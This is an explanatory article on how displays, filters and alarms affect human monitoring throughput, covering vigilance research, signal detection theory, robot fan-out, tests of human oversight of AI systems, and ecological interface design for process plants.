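# Display and visualization designs for human monitoring: how much they add and what they hide

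## Why can a person watch only a few things at once?

Monitoring means watching a process, or reviewing its records, to notice what needs action. Operators of power stations and chemical plants watch banks of screens. Pilots monitor engines, nurses monitor patients' heart rate and oxygen level, and engineers monitor the logs of software, now including AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own. The equipment in these jobs records far more than anyone can read, so designers have made displays that redraw the data, thin it out or point to part of it, hoping that one person can cover more. Such displays seem necessary because a person can check only so many instruments and notices less during a long watch.

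### The work of a monitor

A monitor has to notice that something has changed, identify what it is, judge whether it matters, and act. Suppose an operator is running a chemical reactor from a control room. A valve controls the cooling water that flows around the vessel, and one night it sticks half closed. The reactor temperature, normally 80 °C, starts to rise slowly, and at 83 °C the operator notices that the line on her screen is no longer flat. Too much feed, a bad sensor or too little cooling could each explain it. She finds that the feed is steady, a second sensor agrees with the first, and the water flow is well below its setting, so she identifies the valve as the cause. Then she judges how long she has. At half a degree a minute, the reactor will reach its safety limit of 95 °C in 24 minutes. A colleague can walk to the valve in ten, so she cuts the feed and sends him.

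A display can help with one step without helping with the next. A loud alarm at 83 °C would have made sure she noticed, but the cause would have been just as hard to find. Both limits mainly affect noticing.

### Looking often enough

A person reads one dial at a time. In the 1950s and 1960s John Senders, a researcher in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment), modeled this mathematically by treating each look as a sample of a signal. How fast a signal can change depends on its bandwidth W, the highest frequency it contains, measured in cycles per second (hertz, Hz). By the sampling theorem, about 2W evenly spaced readings a second are enough to reconstruct the signal, including its values between readings. A person who looks less often can miss fast swings.

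If a look at instrument *i* takes *t*ᵢ seconds, the share of the person's time that looking takes up is

share = 2W₁t₁ + 2W₂t₂ + … + 2Wₙtₙ

and it cannot exceed 1. Suppose a panel has 20 instruments with a bandwidth of 0.05 Hz each, so that the fastest swing takes 20 seconds. Each instrument then needs a look every 10 seconds, and the panel as a whole needs 2 looks a second. At 0.4 seconds a look, that takes 80% of the operator's time. Forty such instruments would take 160%, so nobody can cover them. The ceiling is 25, and at the ceiling no time remains for identifying, judging or acting. Even with 20 instruments, an operator who stops for ten seconds to work out why a temperature is rising misses about one look at each of the others.

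People look more often at faster instruments. *Visual sampling processes revisited*, by Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, recounts how Senders had five participants watch six dials and found that the rate of their glances rose linearly with the bandwidth of the pointer. He did not record where the pointers stood during each glance, so he could not tell what prompted it. *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior* sets out three candidate models: looks at a fixed interval, looks in random order with faster dials more likely to come up, and looks whose timing depends on what the pointer is doing. When Eisma and colleagues repeated the experiment with modern eye-tracking equipment, they found the same linear relation but no fixed interval between looks. The chance of a look depended on the pointer's angle and speed, and the position of the fast dials on the panel mattered too.

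The 2W rule is therefore more useful as a benchmark than as a description of how people look at instruments. It assumes a person who wants to know the whole signal, whereas the reactor operator only needs to know when a reading is heading for its limit and can safely neglect a pointer in mid-range. If each look also shows how fast the value is changing, as a trend line does, only half as many looks are needed. Slow processes need far fewer still. At 0.001 Hz, one look about every eight minutes is enough, and the same arithmetic would allow one person to watch 1,250 instruments. By that count, many control rooms should be easy to watch, provided the operator stays as attentive in the second hour as in the first.

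### Watching for a long time

The classic evidence against that assumption comes from the Second World War. British radar observers on long flights over the Bay of Biscay missed more of the blips from German submarines the longer they watched, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. Shalev describes the test Mackworth designed in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*. A 6-inch pointer, like the hand of a clock, moved round a plain white surface one step a second, and participants had to report when it occasionally skipped a step. Shalev gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives it as about 12 per half-hour. By these figures, only one step in 100 to 150 was a skip.

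Psychologists call the fall in detection over a long watch the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council volume on teams that must switch suddenly from waiting to action, describes participants who watched for one hour, two hours, or two half-hours separated by a half-hour break. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first 30 minutes and then more gradually over the rest of the two hours. The break fully restored performance.

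Mackworth also tried adding a second task. Participants who had to wait for a telephone call did worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when the call came after an hour with a message to try harder. Others watched a second board on which an aircraft entered a supposed danger zone, where they were to expect more signals. This made no difference. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of some 75 years of this research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) count the call as an interruption. They read Mackworth as showing that interruptions and feedback on performance reduced or removed the decrement, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

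Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals and found that detection declined early, with the loss essentially complete in about 35 minutes. The loss was small for signals that stayed still and larger for moving ones, which he attributed to tired eyes. He criticized the studies because few experimenters had properly measured how well people detected the signal when fresh, and many averaged their results over 10 to 30 minutes, which blurs the period when detection drops fastest.

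More recent work suggests that the decrement is less uniform than it seemed. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) confirms the usual curve, in which performance falls steeply at first and then more slowly, but notes that this is a group average that individuals rarely follow. The decrement grows when signals are faint and when people are short of sleep. Rest breaks and control over the pace of the task help, while rewards help only briefly. Very easy and very demanding tasks can both produce a decrement. In one study a task of moderate load produced none, but that result does not always replicate. In a study of mammogram reading, radiologists' ability to detect signs of cancer did not decline with time.

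Peter Hancock, a critic of this literature, argues that the decrement is largely an artefact of experimenters forcing people to watch something dull. Hemmerich and colleagues answer that people supervising automated cars also get worse at detecting critical events, even in realistic settings, as do people in surveillance and military monitoring. A control-room operator probably falls between the two cases. She can stand up, talk and choose where to look, but watching a stable plant at three in the morning is much like watching Mackworth's clock.

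The experiments are also inconclusive about what happens with many instruments. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites one in which people watched three displays at once and the decrement began with the first signal. In others, people watched 6 to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decrement, but they missed a fair number of signals throughout. The lack of decrement may just mean that performance was mediocre from the start.

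Psychologists also disagree about what declines. A person may miss more signals because signals become harder to tell from normal events (a loss of discriminability, or d′), or because the person now wants more evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion). To separate the two, an experimenter needs both the hit rate, the share of real signals that people report, and the false alarm rate, the share of normal events that they wrongly report as signals. Klein and Feltmate trace the dispute through six decades. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman played people sounds at 15 or 30 a minute. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, and others for a tone slightly louder than the usual one, which they had to remember. The criterion became stricter in all conditions, but discriminability fell only when the sounds came fast and the listener had to compare each with memory. A 1995 analysis of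 138 experimental conditions found that discriminability fell in most of them, and in a much wider range of tasks.

Part of that loss may be a statistical artefact. When people hardly ever raise a false alarm, the false alarm rate can barely fall, so a stricter criterion lowers only the hits, which looks like a loss of discriminability. David Thomson and colleagues tested this by having people watch a stream of words for four-legged animals. For one group they mixed in the names of other animals, which tempted people into false alarms. When they analysed only the targets and these lures, the criterion still shifted but discriminability did not fall. Klein and Feltmate accept that the artefact is real but don't think it justifies dismissing the loss in every situation. They add a third possibility, that people stop attending for stretches. Recent analyses cited by Hemmerich and colleagues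 point to such lapses and the stricter criterion as the more robust causes.

A brighter or larger signal helps someone who can barely tell a fault from normal operation, but it may do little for someone whose attention has drifted. A sound or an interruption seems more promising in that case.

### What a display can change

Senders's arithmetic suggests that a designer can help by reducing the number of things to look at, making each look shorter, or directing the person's eyes to the right place. The vigilance experiments also give designers a reason to make rare events harder to miss. Designers have tried seven main approaches.

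- Redrawing the data can turn several numbers into one shape, as in an ecological interface, which draws the physical or functional constraints of a process so that a stuck valve appears as a visible imbalance between heat produced and heat removed.
- Filtering keeps a reading or an alarm off the screen until it meets some condition, such as crossing a limit.
- Ranking puts the items that seem most urgent at the top, so that a person who runs out of time has spent it on those.
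- Marking, or highlighting, picks out the items that a rule or model judges abnormal and leaves the rest visible.
- Moving data to another sense, usually hearing, lets a person follow a value by its pitch or tempo while the eyes do something else.
- Aggregating replaces many readings with one, such as an hourly average or a count of errors.
- Summarizing replaces a long record with a short account in words, which a language model can now write.

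Most of these compress the data, so the person sees less than the equipment recorded. Filters, averages and summaries all do this, and so does a ranked list if the reader stops partway down. Marking leaves everything on the screen, but someone who reads only the marked items has in effect filtered out the rest. Redrawing the data or turning it into sound may keep all of it or drop some, depending on the design.

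Compression lets a person monitor 40 instruments, or 4,000, with two and a half looks a second. The harm it does depends on what the missing data would have shown, and when. Suppose the reactor operator had a display that stayed blank until the temperature reached 90 °C. She could safely ignore it on every normal night, and she would not have to notice a slight slope in a line at 83 °C. But on the night the valve stuck, she would have had 10 minutes before the safety limit instead of 24, and her colleague needs all 10 just to reach the valve.

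## How is monitoring throughput measured?

Items per hour, the obvious measure of how much a person can monitor, is misleading because it leaves out how many faults the person catches and how early. The display that stays blank until 90 °C would raise the reactor operator's count by letting her cover dozens of reactors, but she would lose warning time. A reviewer can also raise her count by skimming. If one record in 100 contains a fault, a reviewer who reads 15 records an hour and catches 60% of the faults in them finds 0.09 faults an hour, or about one every 11 hours. A colleague who skims 30 records an hour and catches 20% finds 0.06 faults an hour, a third fewer from twice as many records.

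Effective monitoring throughput is the number of items or processes a person covers per hour at a stated hit rate and false alarm rate. Both rates are needed because a reviewer can catch every fault by flagging every record, or avoid all false alarms by flagging none. The percentage of correct judgments doesn't help much, because if one case in 1,000 is a fault, a reviewer who flags nothing is right 99.9% of the time.

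### Telling faults from normal cases

The distinction between discriminability and criterion comes from signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s. The theory starts from the four possible outcomes of a judgment.

| | Person flags it | Person lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Hit | Miss |
| Normal case | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The top row gives the hit rate, H, and the bottom row the false alarm rate, F.

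The theory supposes that each case gives the observer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Normal cases vary in this, and so do faults, so the amounts form two bell curves, with the curve for faults further to the right. Where the curves overlap, a normal case can look worse than a real fault. The observer picks a point on the scale, the criterion, and flags everything beyond it. Moving the criterion to the left catches more faults but also raises more false alarms. If the curves are equally wide, two formulas recover the picture from the two rates:

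d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. The criterion, c, is how far the observer's threshold for reporting lies from the midpoint between the peaks, and a positive value means the observer is reluctant to report.

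An inspector who flags 84% of faults and 16% of normal cases has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. A colleague who flags 50% of faults and 2.3% of normal cases also has a d′ of 2, but his c is 1. He looks much worse on hits alone, though his equal d′ means he can tell faults from normal cases just as well. His higher c means he wants more evidence before he reports a fault. He needs a reason to report on less evidence, so a clearer display is probably the wrong remedy for him.

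The same formulas apply to a person, a machine, or the two working together, which Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, count among the theory's advantages. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, had student pilots keep a cursor on a target with a joystick while they watched a traffic display for aircraft that would pass too close. An alert helped them. One version flagged 36 of 46 conflicts and 10 of 34 harmless aircraft, and another flagged 42 conflicts and 16 harmless aircraft. The formulas give a d′ of 1.3 for the first version and 1.4 for the second, and a c of −0.1 for the first and −0.6 for the second. The two versions distinguished conflicts from harmless traffic about equally well, and differed mainly in how much evidence it took to trigger them.

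The standard theory also assumes, as Parasuraman and colleagues note, that every case is clearly either a signal or noise, but many cases in monitoring are ambiguous. A reactor that has drifted from 80 °C to 83 °C may have a stuck valve or may settle by itself. The tester has to decide what counts as a signal, and that decision changes both the hit rate and the false alarm rate. Another problem is that z is infinite when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, which often happens in short tests where people raise no false alarms.

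### When faults are rare

Neither d′ nor c shows how many of the alarms in a real control room are worth answering, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are faults. If the base rate is b, then

share of alarms that are real = bH ÷ [bH + (1 − b)F]

Suppose an alarm has a hit rate of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 0.05, and one case in 1,000 is a fault. In 1,000 cases, it produces on average 0.9 real alarms and about 50 false ones (5% of the 999 normal cases). Only about 1.8% of the alarms are real, so an operator who checks each one will find a fault about once in 56 tries. The false alarm rate, 5%, is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false, 98%.

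A stricter criterion makes a larger share of alarms real, but it also lowers the hit rate. This alarm is already good, with a d′ of 2.9, yet to make half of its alarms real without improving its d′, a designer would have to raise the criterion until the hit rate fell to about 31%. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) observe in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that only a small proportion of warnings may be real even when a very sensitive detector uses a very strict threshold. Wickens and Colcombe mention air traffic control systems in which well over half of the conflict alerts may be false.

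### An invented example

The following example is invented, except for one figure. A system produces 1,200 records a day, 12 of which contain a fault. One reviewer has 8 hours, needs 4 minutes a record, and has a hit rate of 0.6. She also wrongly flags 5% of the normal records she reads.

Unaided, she reads 120 randomly chosen records a day. They contain 1.2 faults on average, and she finds 60% of them, or 0.72. A display that cut reading time by 38%, the saving in a study of AgentGUI, an overview for event logs, would reduce her time per record to about 2.5 minutes. She would then read 193 records a day and find about 1.16 faults. If she instead had a filter that passed 120 records with a hit rate of 0.8, those records would contain 9.6 of the 12 faults. She would find 60% of those, or 5.76, but would never see the 2.4 faults that the filter removed.

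| | Records read | Faults found | False alarms raised | Faults in unread records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 120 | 0.72 | 5.9 | 10.8 |
| Faster display | 193 | 1.16 | 9.6 | 10.1 |
| Filter | 120 | 5.76 | 5.5 | 2.4 |

Her throughput is 15 records an hour unaided and 24 with the faster display, both at a hit rate of 0.6. With the filter, she covers all 1,200 records, or 150 an hour, at a combined hit rate of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The filter helps so much because it raises the share of faulty records in her pile from 1% to 8%. Half of the records she flags are now real faults, up from about one in nine.

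The filter leaves the fewest faults unread of any option in the table, but if it doesn't recognize a certain kind of fault, it will drop that kind every day. The unaided reviewer picks records at random, so every kind of fault has a chance of turning up eventually, and she can estimate from her sample how many faults she hasn't seen. Checking for faults that the filter dropped is slow. If she spent half an hour a day on a random sample of the 1,080 rejected records, she would find a fault about once in 100 working days.

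The two aids also work together. With a faster display she could read 193 filtered records, so the designer could loosen the filter's criterion, which is a better use of the time saved than finishing early. If the filter's d′ stayed the same, its hit rate would rise to about 0.87. She would then find 6.3 faults a day, and the filter would hide 1.5.

These results depend on several assumptions, chiefly that her hit rate stays at 0.6. It may fall if she reads faster, and it probably won't be the same in the eighth hour as in the first. Hit rates also change with how rare faults are, and the filter changes how rare they are among the records she reads. The faster display would stop being an improvement if her hit rate fell below 0.37, which is plausible for someone in a hurry. With the filter, she would do worse than unaided only if her hit rate fell below 0.075. The example also assumes that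 all faults matter equally, that faulty records take no longer to read than normal ones, and that her mistakes are independent of the filter's. If the filter passes only the blatant faults, she will catch more than 60% of those but never see the subtle ones.

### A person and an alarm as two detectors

The filter comes before the reviewer, and a fault has to get past both to count as found. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this arrangement for flight decks, power plants and automated factories. They treated the alarm and the operator as two detectors in series. The alarm judges the process first. When it sounds, the operator can check the data and confirm or reject its verdict. If the operator responds only to alarms, and the two make independent mistakes, their rates multiply:

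H = H(alarm) × H(operator)

F = F(alarm) × F(operator)

The alarm and operator together then raise fewer false alarms than either would alone, but also miss more faults. Sorkin and Woods allowed for partly correlated mistakes, as when a bad sensor misleads both the alarm and the operator who checks it.

Designers usually set an alarm's criterion to get the best hit and false alarm rates from the alarm by itself. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is not the best for the operator and alarm together, because how the operator works depends on what the alarm does. When alarms are frequent, an operator with little time has to rush through them or ignore some, which lowers her hit rate. Sorkin and Woods concluded that designers could gain a lot by adjusting the alarm to the operator's workload. Wickens and Colcombe take the analysis to imply that an operator with an alarm may outperform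 an operator alone only when false alarms are relatively rare.

Wickens and Colcombe's own experiments seem to show the opposite. The alert that raised more false alarms made pilots less inclined to comply with it, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the joystick task. That alert also missed fewer conflicts, which presumably let them ignore the traffic display while it was silent. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that designers are justified in accepting more false alarms. But conflicts made up 46 of the 80 events, so even this alert was right 72% of the times it went off. With one conflict in 1,000 events, it would have been right 0.2% of those times, and the pilots would probably have stopped checking.

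In that cockpit, as in most control rooms, people could look at the data without waiting for an alarm. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the most that such a person can gain from an alarm. The person does best by shifting her criterion, requiring less evidence of a fault after the alarm sounds and more while it is silent. In their example, the person and the alarm each have a d′ of 1, a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm, and, judging by the criterion they give, faults are as common as normal cases. Alone, the person should flag 88% of the faults and 58% of the normal cases. With the alarm, she should flag 97% of the faults that set it off and 57% of those that don't. Overall, she still catches 88% of the faults, but her false alarm rate drops to 45%, which gives a combined d′ of 1.3.

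That is about the most that two detectors with a d′ of 1 can achieve in this way. If the alarm passed on its full evidence instead of a yes or no, they could reach 1.41, the square root of 1² + 1². Meyer and Kuchar give an approximation for the yes-or-no case:

combined d′ ≈ √(d′ₕ² + d′ₐ² − 0.3 d′ₕd′ₐ)

where *h* stands for the human and *a* for the aid. When one detector is much better than the other, the worse one adds almost nothing. A person with a d′ of 1 gains 0.08 from an alarm with a d′ of 0.5. An alarm with a d′ of 2 gains 0.06 from her.

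People fall short of these ceilings. They do worse than they would unaided if they trust a poor alarm too much, and worse than the alarm alone if they trust a good one too little. Meyer and Kuchar find that a person and an alarm together outperform both the person alone and the alarm alone only within a narrow range of trust. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) cites earlier research in which people shifted their criterion in the right direction after seeing an aid's output, but by less than they should have. Meyer and Kuchar describe an exception, in which participants listened for a sound while a light indicated when it was likely. When the light was highly reliable, they seemed to pay less attention to the sound, even though the sound by itself was still the better evidence. In another experiment, people looked for a slightly longer line among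 16, and a cue helped only if it showed which group of lines to look at.

### How many robots can one person run?

Robotics researchers ask about throughput in terms of fan-out, the number of robots that one person can operate at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is roughly how long it can go without attention. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, then proposed the formula

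fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

Activity time is how long a robot makes progress after a command, and interaction time is how long the person needs to interact with it. Suppose a robot keeps moving during two minutes of instruction and then works by itself for ten more. Its activity time is 12 minutes and its interaction time is two, so one person can run six such robots (12 ÷ 2).

Olsen and Wood tested this with eight people who raced for prizes to find targets in simulated mazes, with 18 robots available. Fan-out was 1.46 with robots that stopped at every obstacle, 2.94 with robots that bounced off obstacles, and 5.11 with robots that planned a way round them. Activity time rose almost in proportion, as the formula predicts when the interface stays the same. The researchers then lowered the screen's resolution, so that the maze no longer fitted and people had to scroll. Fan-out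 with the same planning robots fell from 5.11 to 3.97, so the worse display reduced the operators' capacity by about a fifth.

The fan-out formula has limits as a measure of monitoring. Interaction time includes looking over all the robots to choose one and remembering what it was doing, so it grows with the number of robots. Some tasks also don't have enough work for all the robots a person could handle. Olsen and Wood counted a robot as active whenever it was moving, which was reasonable in their mazes but would also count a robot that was doing the wrong thing. Fan-out therefore measures how many robots a person keeps busy, not the person's hit rate.

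It also leaves out the time a robot spends waiting for the person. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added it:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + wait time) + 1

With ten minutes of neglect time and two of interaction, the predicted fan-out (the number of robots one operator can handle) is six if no robot has to wait and three if each waits three minutes. Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones. When a drone needed help, the wait averaged 35 seconds if the operator was busy with another drone and 264 seconds if the operator hadn't noticed. Failure to notice accounted for 63% of all waiting when there was little replanning to do and 72% when there was more. Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%.

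The participants used four versions of a planning display. One highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and recommended schedule changes. Its users became so absorbed in fixing predicted bottlenecks that they lost track of the drones and could not effectively control all four. Only three people used each version, so this evidence is anecdotal, but a helpful display could plausibly distract users in this way.

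Cummings and Mitchell regard even their revised formula as an upper limit. They also cite studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In Senders's arithmetic, the panel of 20 instruments already kept the operator busy 80% of the time. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo also found evidence in simulations that operators may be more effective when working below their maximum capacity.

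### What a fair test records

The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, calls human oversight of AI systems effective when human involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, also judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish between taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and the most demanding case, in which the person and the AI together outperform either alone.

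Harm is hard to observe in a short experiment, so most tests of displays measure error detection instead. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply signal detection theory to error detection in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* describes two online experiments in which participants checked information that an AI had extracted. How well they detected errors depended on both what they learned beforehand and the design of what they saw during the task.

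*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), a report on a week-long seminar, recommends comparing interfaces directly. Its proposed measures include detection, efficiency, mental load, time to resolve a problem, and the AI's performance with and without oversight. The last measure matters because the reviewer's time is wasted if a filter works as well without a reviewer as with one. A fair test therefore compares the person alone, the aid alone, and the two together.

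Accuracy means both the hit rate and the false alarm rate, and the hit rate has to be the share of all faults in the original data that the reviewer catches. With the filter on, the reviewer in the invented example catches 60% of the faults in the records she is shown, but 48% of all the faults. A tester who plants faults only in records that the display shows will report 60%.

Timing should start when the fault begins. Starting when the person opens the record or selects the drone leaves out the wait before anyone notices the fault, which was by far the longest delay in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment. The measured time should also include the time people spend on false alarms and on going back to the raw data.

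Testers should measure people's confidence separately and compare it with their accuracy case by case. A display that hides conflicting readings can make people more confident in a wrong diagnosis, and a questionnaire about how useful they found the display would count this as a success.

Keeping faults rare is the hardest requirement to meet. To tell a hit rate of 0.6 from one of 0.7 with reasonable certainty, a tester needs about 350 faults for each display. If 1% of records are faulty and each takes 4 minutes to read, that is about 2,300 hours of reading per display. Testers understandably make faults common instead, as Wickens and Colcombe did. They should at least report the base rate and both error rates, so that others can work out how many alarms would be real in practice, and run some longer sessions with few faults to see whether the hit rate holds.

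Practice and motivation can also change the result. Olsen and Wood found that some of their early participants just put in the time to collect their money, and fan-out was much higher once they offered prizes. None of those early participants worked with the robots for more than two hours, which left no time to learn strategies such as bringing up robots from behind. Operators who have used their old display for years will also be clumsy with a new one at first, so a short test may underrate the new display. The test may also overrate it if people pay closer attention only because the display is new.

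## Do displays that show how a process works help operators catch faults?

Researchers have tested one such design, the ecological interface, over months, long enough for its novelty to wear off. It draws the constraints of a process, such as the rule that water entering a tank must either stay there or leave. Its inventors wanted to help operators deal with faults that nobody had foreseen. In tests, it has most clearly helped operators notice and diagnose unfamiliar faults, but it depends heavily on good sensors.

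### Faults that nobody foresaw

The idea came out of research on nuclear safety at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. In the 1960s, researchers there reviewed 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air transport accidents. The errors occurred when operators faced unfamiliar situations that designers had not foreseen or could not have foreseen. In normal conditions, a trained operator could often make up for a poor display.

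Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, divide events by who is prepared for them. Operators handle familiar events by routine. For rarer events that designers anticipated, operators have a procedure or the system responds automatically. When an event is new to everyone, the operator has to improvise. Designers usually choose what to display by listing possible faults and working out what an operator would need to see to diagnose each one, but this method cannot cover faults missing from the list. Rasmussen and Vicente had argued earlier, in *Coping with human errors through system design*, that better training doesn't solve the problem either, and they wanted interfaces that also help people recover from errors.

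Their solution was to describe how a plant behaves when it works, instead of all the ways it can fail. In a working plant, the variables obey certain relations, which follow from the laws of physics and from the plant's design and purpose. A fault breaks at least one of these relations, so an operator who can see them all can in principle detect any fault, including one that nobody has imagined. Since nobody knows which relation will break, the display has to include every relation that matters to the plant's goals and every variable in each one.

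### Five descriptions of one tank

To find these relations, the designer draws an abstraction hierarchy, which describes the system at several levels. Vicente and Rasmussen use five levels for process plants. The table applies them to an invented tank that supplies a factory with water.

| Level | What it describes | The tank |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Supplying 10 m³ of water an hour |
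| Abstract function | Flows of mass, energy or information, and the laws they obey | Water in equals water out plus water gained |
| Generalized function | The basic functions that the system performs | Storing and pumping |
| Physical function | The components, their condition and their connections | Inlet valve 60% open, pump running |
| Physical form | What the components look like and where they are | A steel tank behind the pump house |

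An operator can read down the table to see how the system achieves something, and up to see why a part is there. This structure helps with diagnosis because a person can start at a high level, with little detail, and follow only the relevant branch. Vicente and Rasmussen give the example of someone repairing a television. Once she knows that the power supply is at fault, she can ignore every component unrelated to it.

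Conventional control screens mostly show the level of components, often as mimic diagrams, which are drawings of the pipes, pumps and valves with a reading next to each. The operator has to work out the higher levels in her head. Some control rooms had no overview of the process, including the one at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales before its explosion in 1994.

### A leak with every reading in range

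Suppose the tank has straight sides and a floor area of 2 m². The law at the level of abstract function is then

rate at which the level rises = (inflow − outflow) ÷ floor area

The inflow and outflow alarms sound below 8 or above 12 m³ an hour, and the level alarm sounds below 1.5 or above 2.5 m. An automatic controller opens the inlet valve further whenever the level drops. Then a joint under the tank starts to leak 1 m³ an hour. The level dips, the controller lets in more water, and the readings settle at an inflow of 11 m³ an hour, an outflow of 10 and a level of 2 m. All three are within their limits, so no alarm sounds even though the tank is losing 24 m³ a day.

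With those flows, the level should be rising by (11 − 10) ÷ 2 = 0.5 m an hour, but it is steady, so 1 m³ an hour is going somewhere else. An operator could work this out from the three numbers on a mimic diagram, but with dozens of tanks to watch, she probably won't think to do it.

An ecological display can show the flows and level graphically, so the operator doesn't have to do the arithmetic. A horizontal bar for the inflow sits above one for the outflow, with their left ends aligned, and a line joins their right ends. The line is vertical when the flows match and leans when they don't. Next to the bars, an arrow on the tank shows how fast the level is moving. In a tank with no leak, the arrow gets longer as the line leans further. With the leak, the line leans but there is no arrow, so the operator can see the mismatch even if she wasn't thinking of a leak. She still has to find the cause,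 because the display would look the same if the outflow meter read 1 m³ an hour too low.

### Seeing instead of calculating

The hierarchy determines what to show. To decide how to show it, Vicente and Rasmussen distinguish three levels of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour is practised movement that needs no deliberate thought, like steering a car round a bend. In rule-based behaviour, a familiar cue prompts a known action. In knowledge-based behaviour, a person reasons from an understanding of how the system works, which is slow and error-prone but the only way to deal with something new.

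Seeing tends to be both faster and safer than calculating. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik in which people judged sizes either by eye or by arithmetic. People who judged by eye were rarely exactly right but always close. More people got the exact answer by arithmetic, but the spread of their answers was more than ten times as large.

Operators generally prefer to follow cues, even when a display makes that dangerous. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators judged how much water was in the reactor's cooling circuit by the level in the pressurizer, a vessel connected to it. This normally worked, but when the water began to boil and pockets of steam formed, the level no longer indicated the amount, and the operators wrongly concluded that there was plenty. Vicente and Rasmussen argue that the display should have shown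 them directly that the water had reached its boiling point.

They derive one design principle for each level of behaviour. To support skill, the operator should be able to act on the drawing itself, for instance by dragging the end of the inflow bar to adjust the valve. To support rules, each cue should correspond to one constraint, so that a leaning line without an arrow always means that the amounts of water don't add up. To support knowledge, the screen should show the whole hierarchy, so that an operator facing an unfamiliar fault can reason about the plant without keeping all of it in her head.

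### Months with a simulated plant

Much of the early evidence comes from DURESS, a computer simulation of a plant with two water reservoirs. In the first test, which Vicente and Rasmussen summarize, one display showed the component settings and the operator's target values. The ecological display also showed the functional variables from the higher levels of the hierarchy. Participants watched for 25 to 30 seconds, then recalled the readings and diagnosed the state of the plant. They had no training in diagnosis and didn't know which faults to expect.

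Participants diagnosed faults better with the ecological display, but mainly if they were experts in the underlying theory, presumably because a drawing of a mass balance is less useful to someone unfamiliar with the concept. Those who remembered the functional variables accurately also tended to diagnose accurately, while memory for component settings made no significant difference.

This left open whether practice would close the gap between the displays. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* describes a six-month study with a later version of DURESS, in which one group used an ecological display and another a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments. Both groups started up, adjusted and shut down the plant, and dealt with routine and unusual faults. Overall, the group with the ecological display detected and corrected faults faster and diagnosed them more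 accurately, so they can't simply have been trading accuracy for speed. But individuals differed substantially, so the average is a poor guide to how much a particular operator would gain.

*Ecological interface design and computer network management* bears more directly on monitoring throughput, because its experiment varied both the size of a computer network and how often faults occurred. People detected faults faster with the ecological display in all conditions. They also detected a larger share of the faults and diagnosed them more accurately, but only when faults were more frequent. If that holds elsewhere, a test with a light workload may show that a display helps people detect faults faster, but not that it helps them detect more faults.

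### Professional operators

In *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control*, Jamieson (2007) tested three groups of professional operators on an industrial simulator. One group used the plant's current screens, one used an ecological display based only on an analysis of the plant, and one used an ecological display that also included information about the operators' tasks. Operators using either ecological display finished trials faster and with fewer control actions than those using the current screens. Jamieson reports better diagnoses and higher performance scores only for the version with task information. Operators may therefore need a display that helps them decide what to check next as well as one that describes the plant.

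Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) tested the claim about unforeseen faults more directly in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*. They brought six licensed nuclear crews to a simulator of the crews' own type of plant, a 1,200-megawatt boiling water reactor, and compared three sets of screens for the turbine side. The traditional screens were computer versions of the old wall panels. The advanced screens kept the mimic diagrams but added graphics and small trend charts that process experts had chosen. The ecological screens followed Vicente and Rasmussen's method. Each turbine operator used every set twice, once for a disturbance that plant procedures covered and once for one that they didn't.

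No alarm sounded for the first five to ten minutes of each scenario, so the researchers could assess monitoring separately from the response that followed. An expert observer awarded points for actions that specialists had defined beforehand. When procedures didn't cover the disturbance, operators with ecological screens scored markedly higher before the first alarm than those with either of the other sets. The differences were negligible in the other conditions, including in the 30 to 40 minutes after the alarm. Lau and colleagues suggest that by then operators were mostly carrying out plans they had already made, using the same controls with every display.

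Operators also rated the work as easier with both the advanced and the ecological screens than with the traditional ones, but the advanced screens did not noticeably improve performance. A questionnaire alone would not have shown the difference between the advanced and ecological screens.

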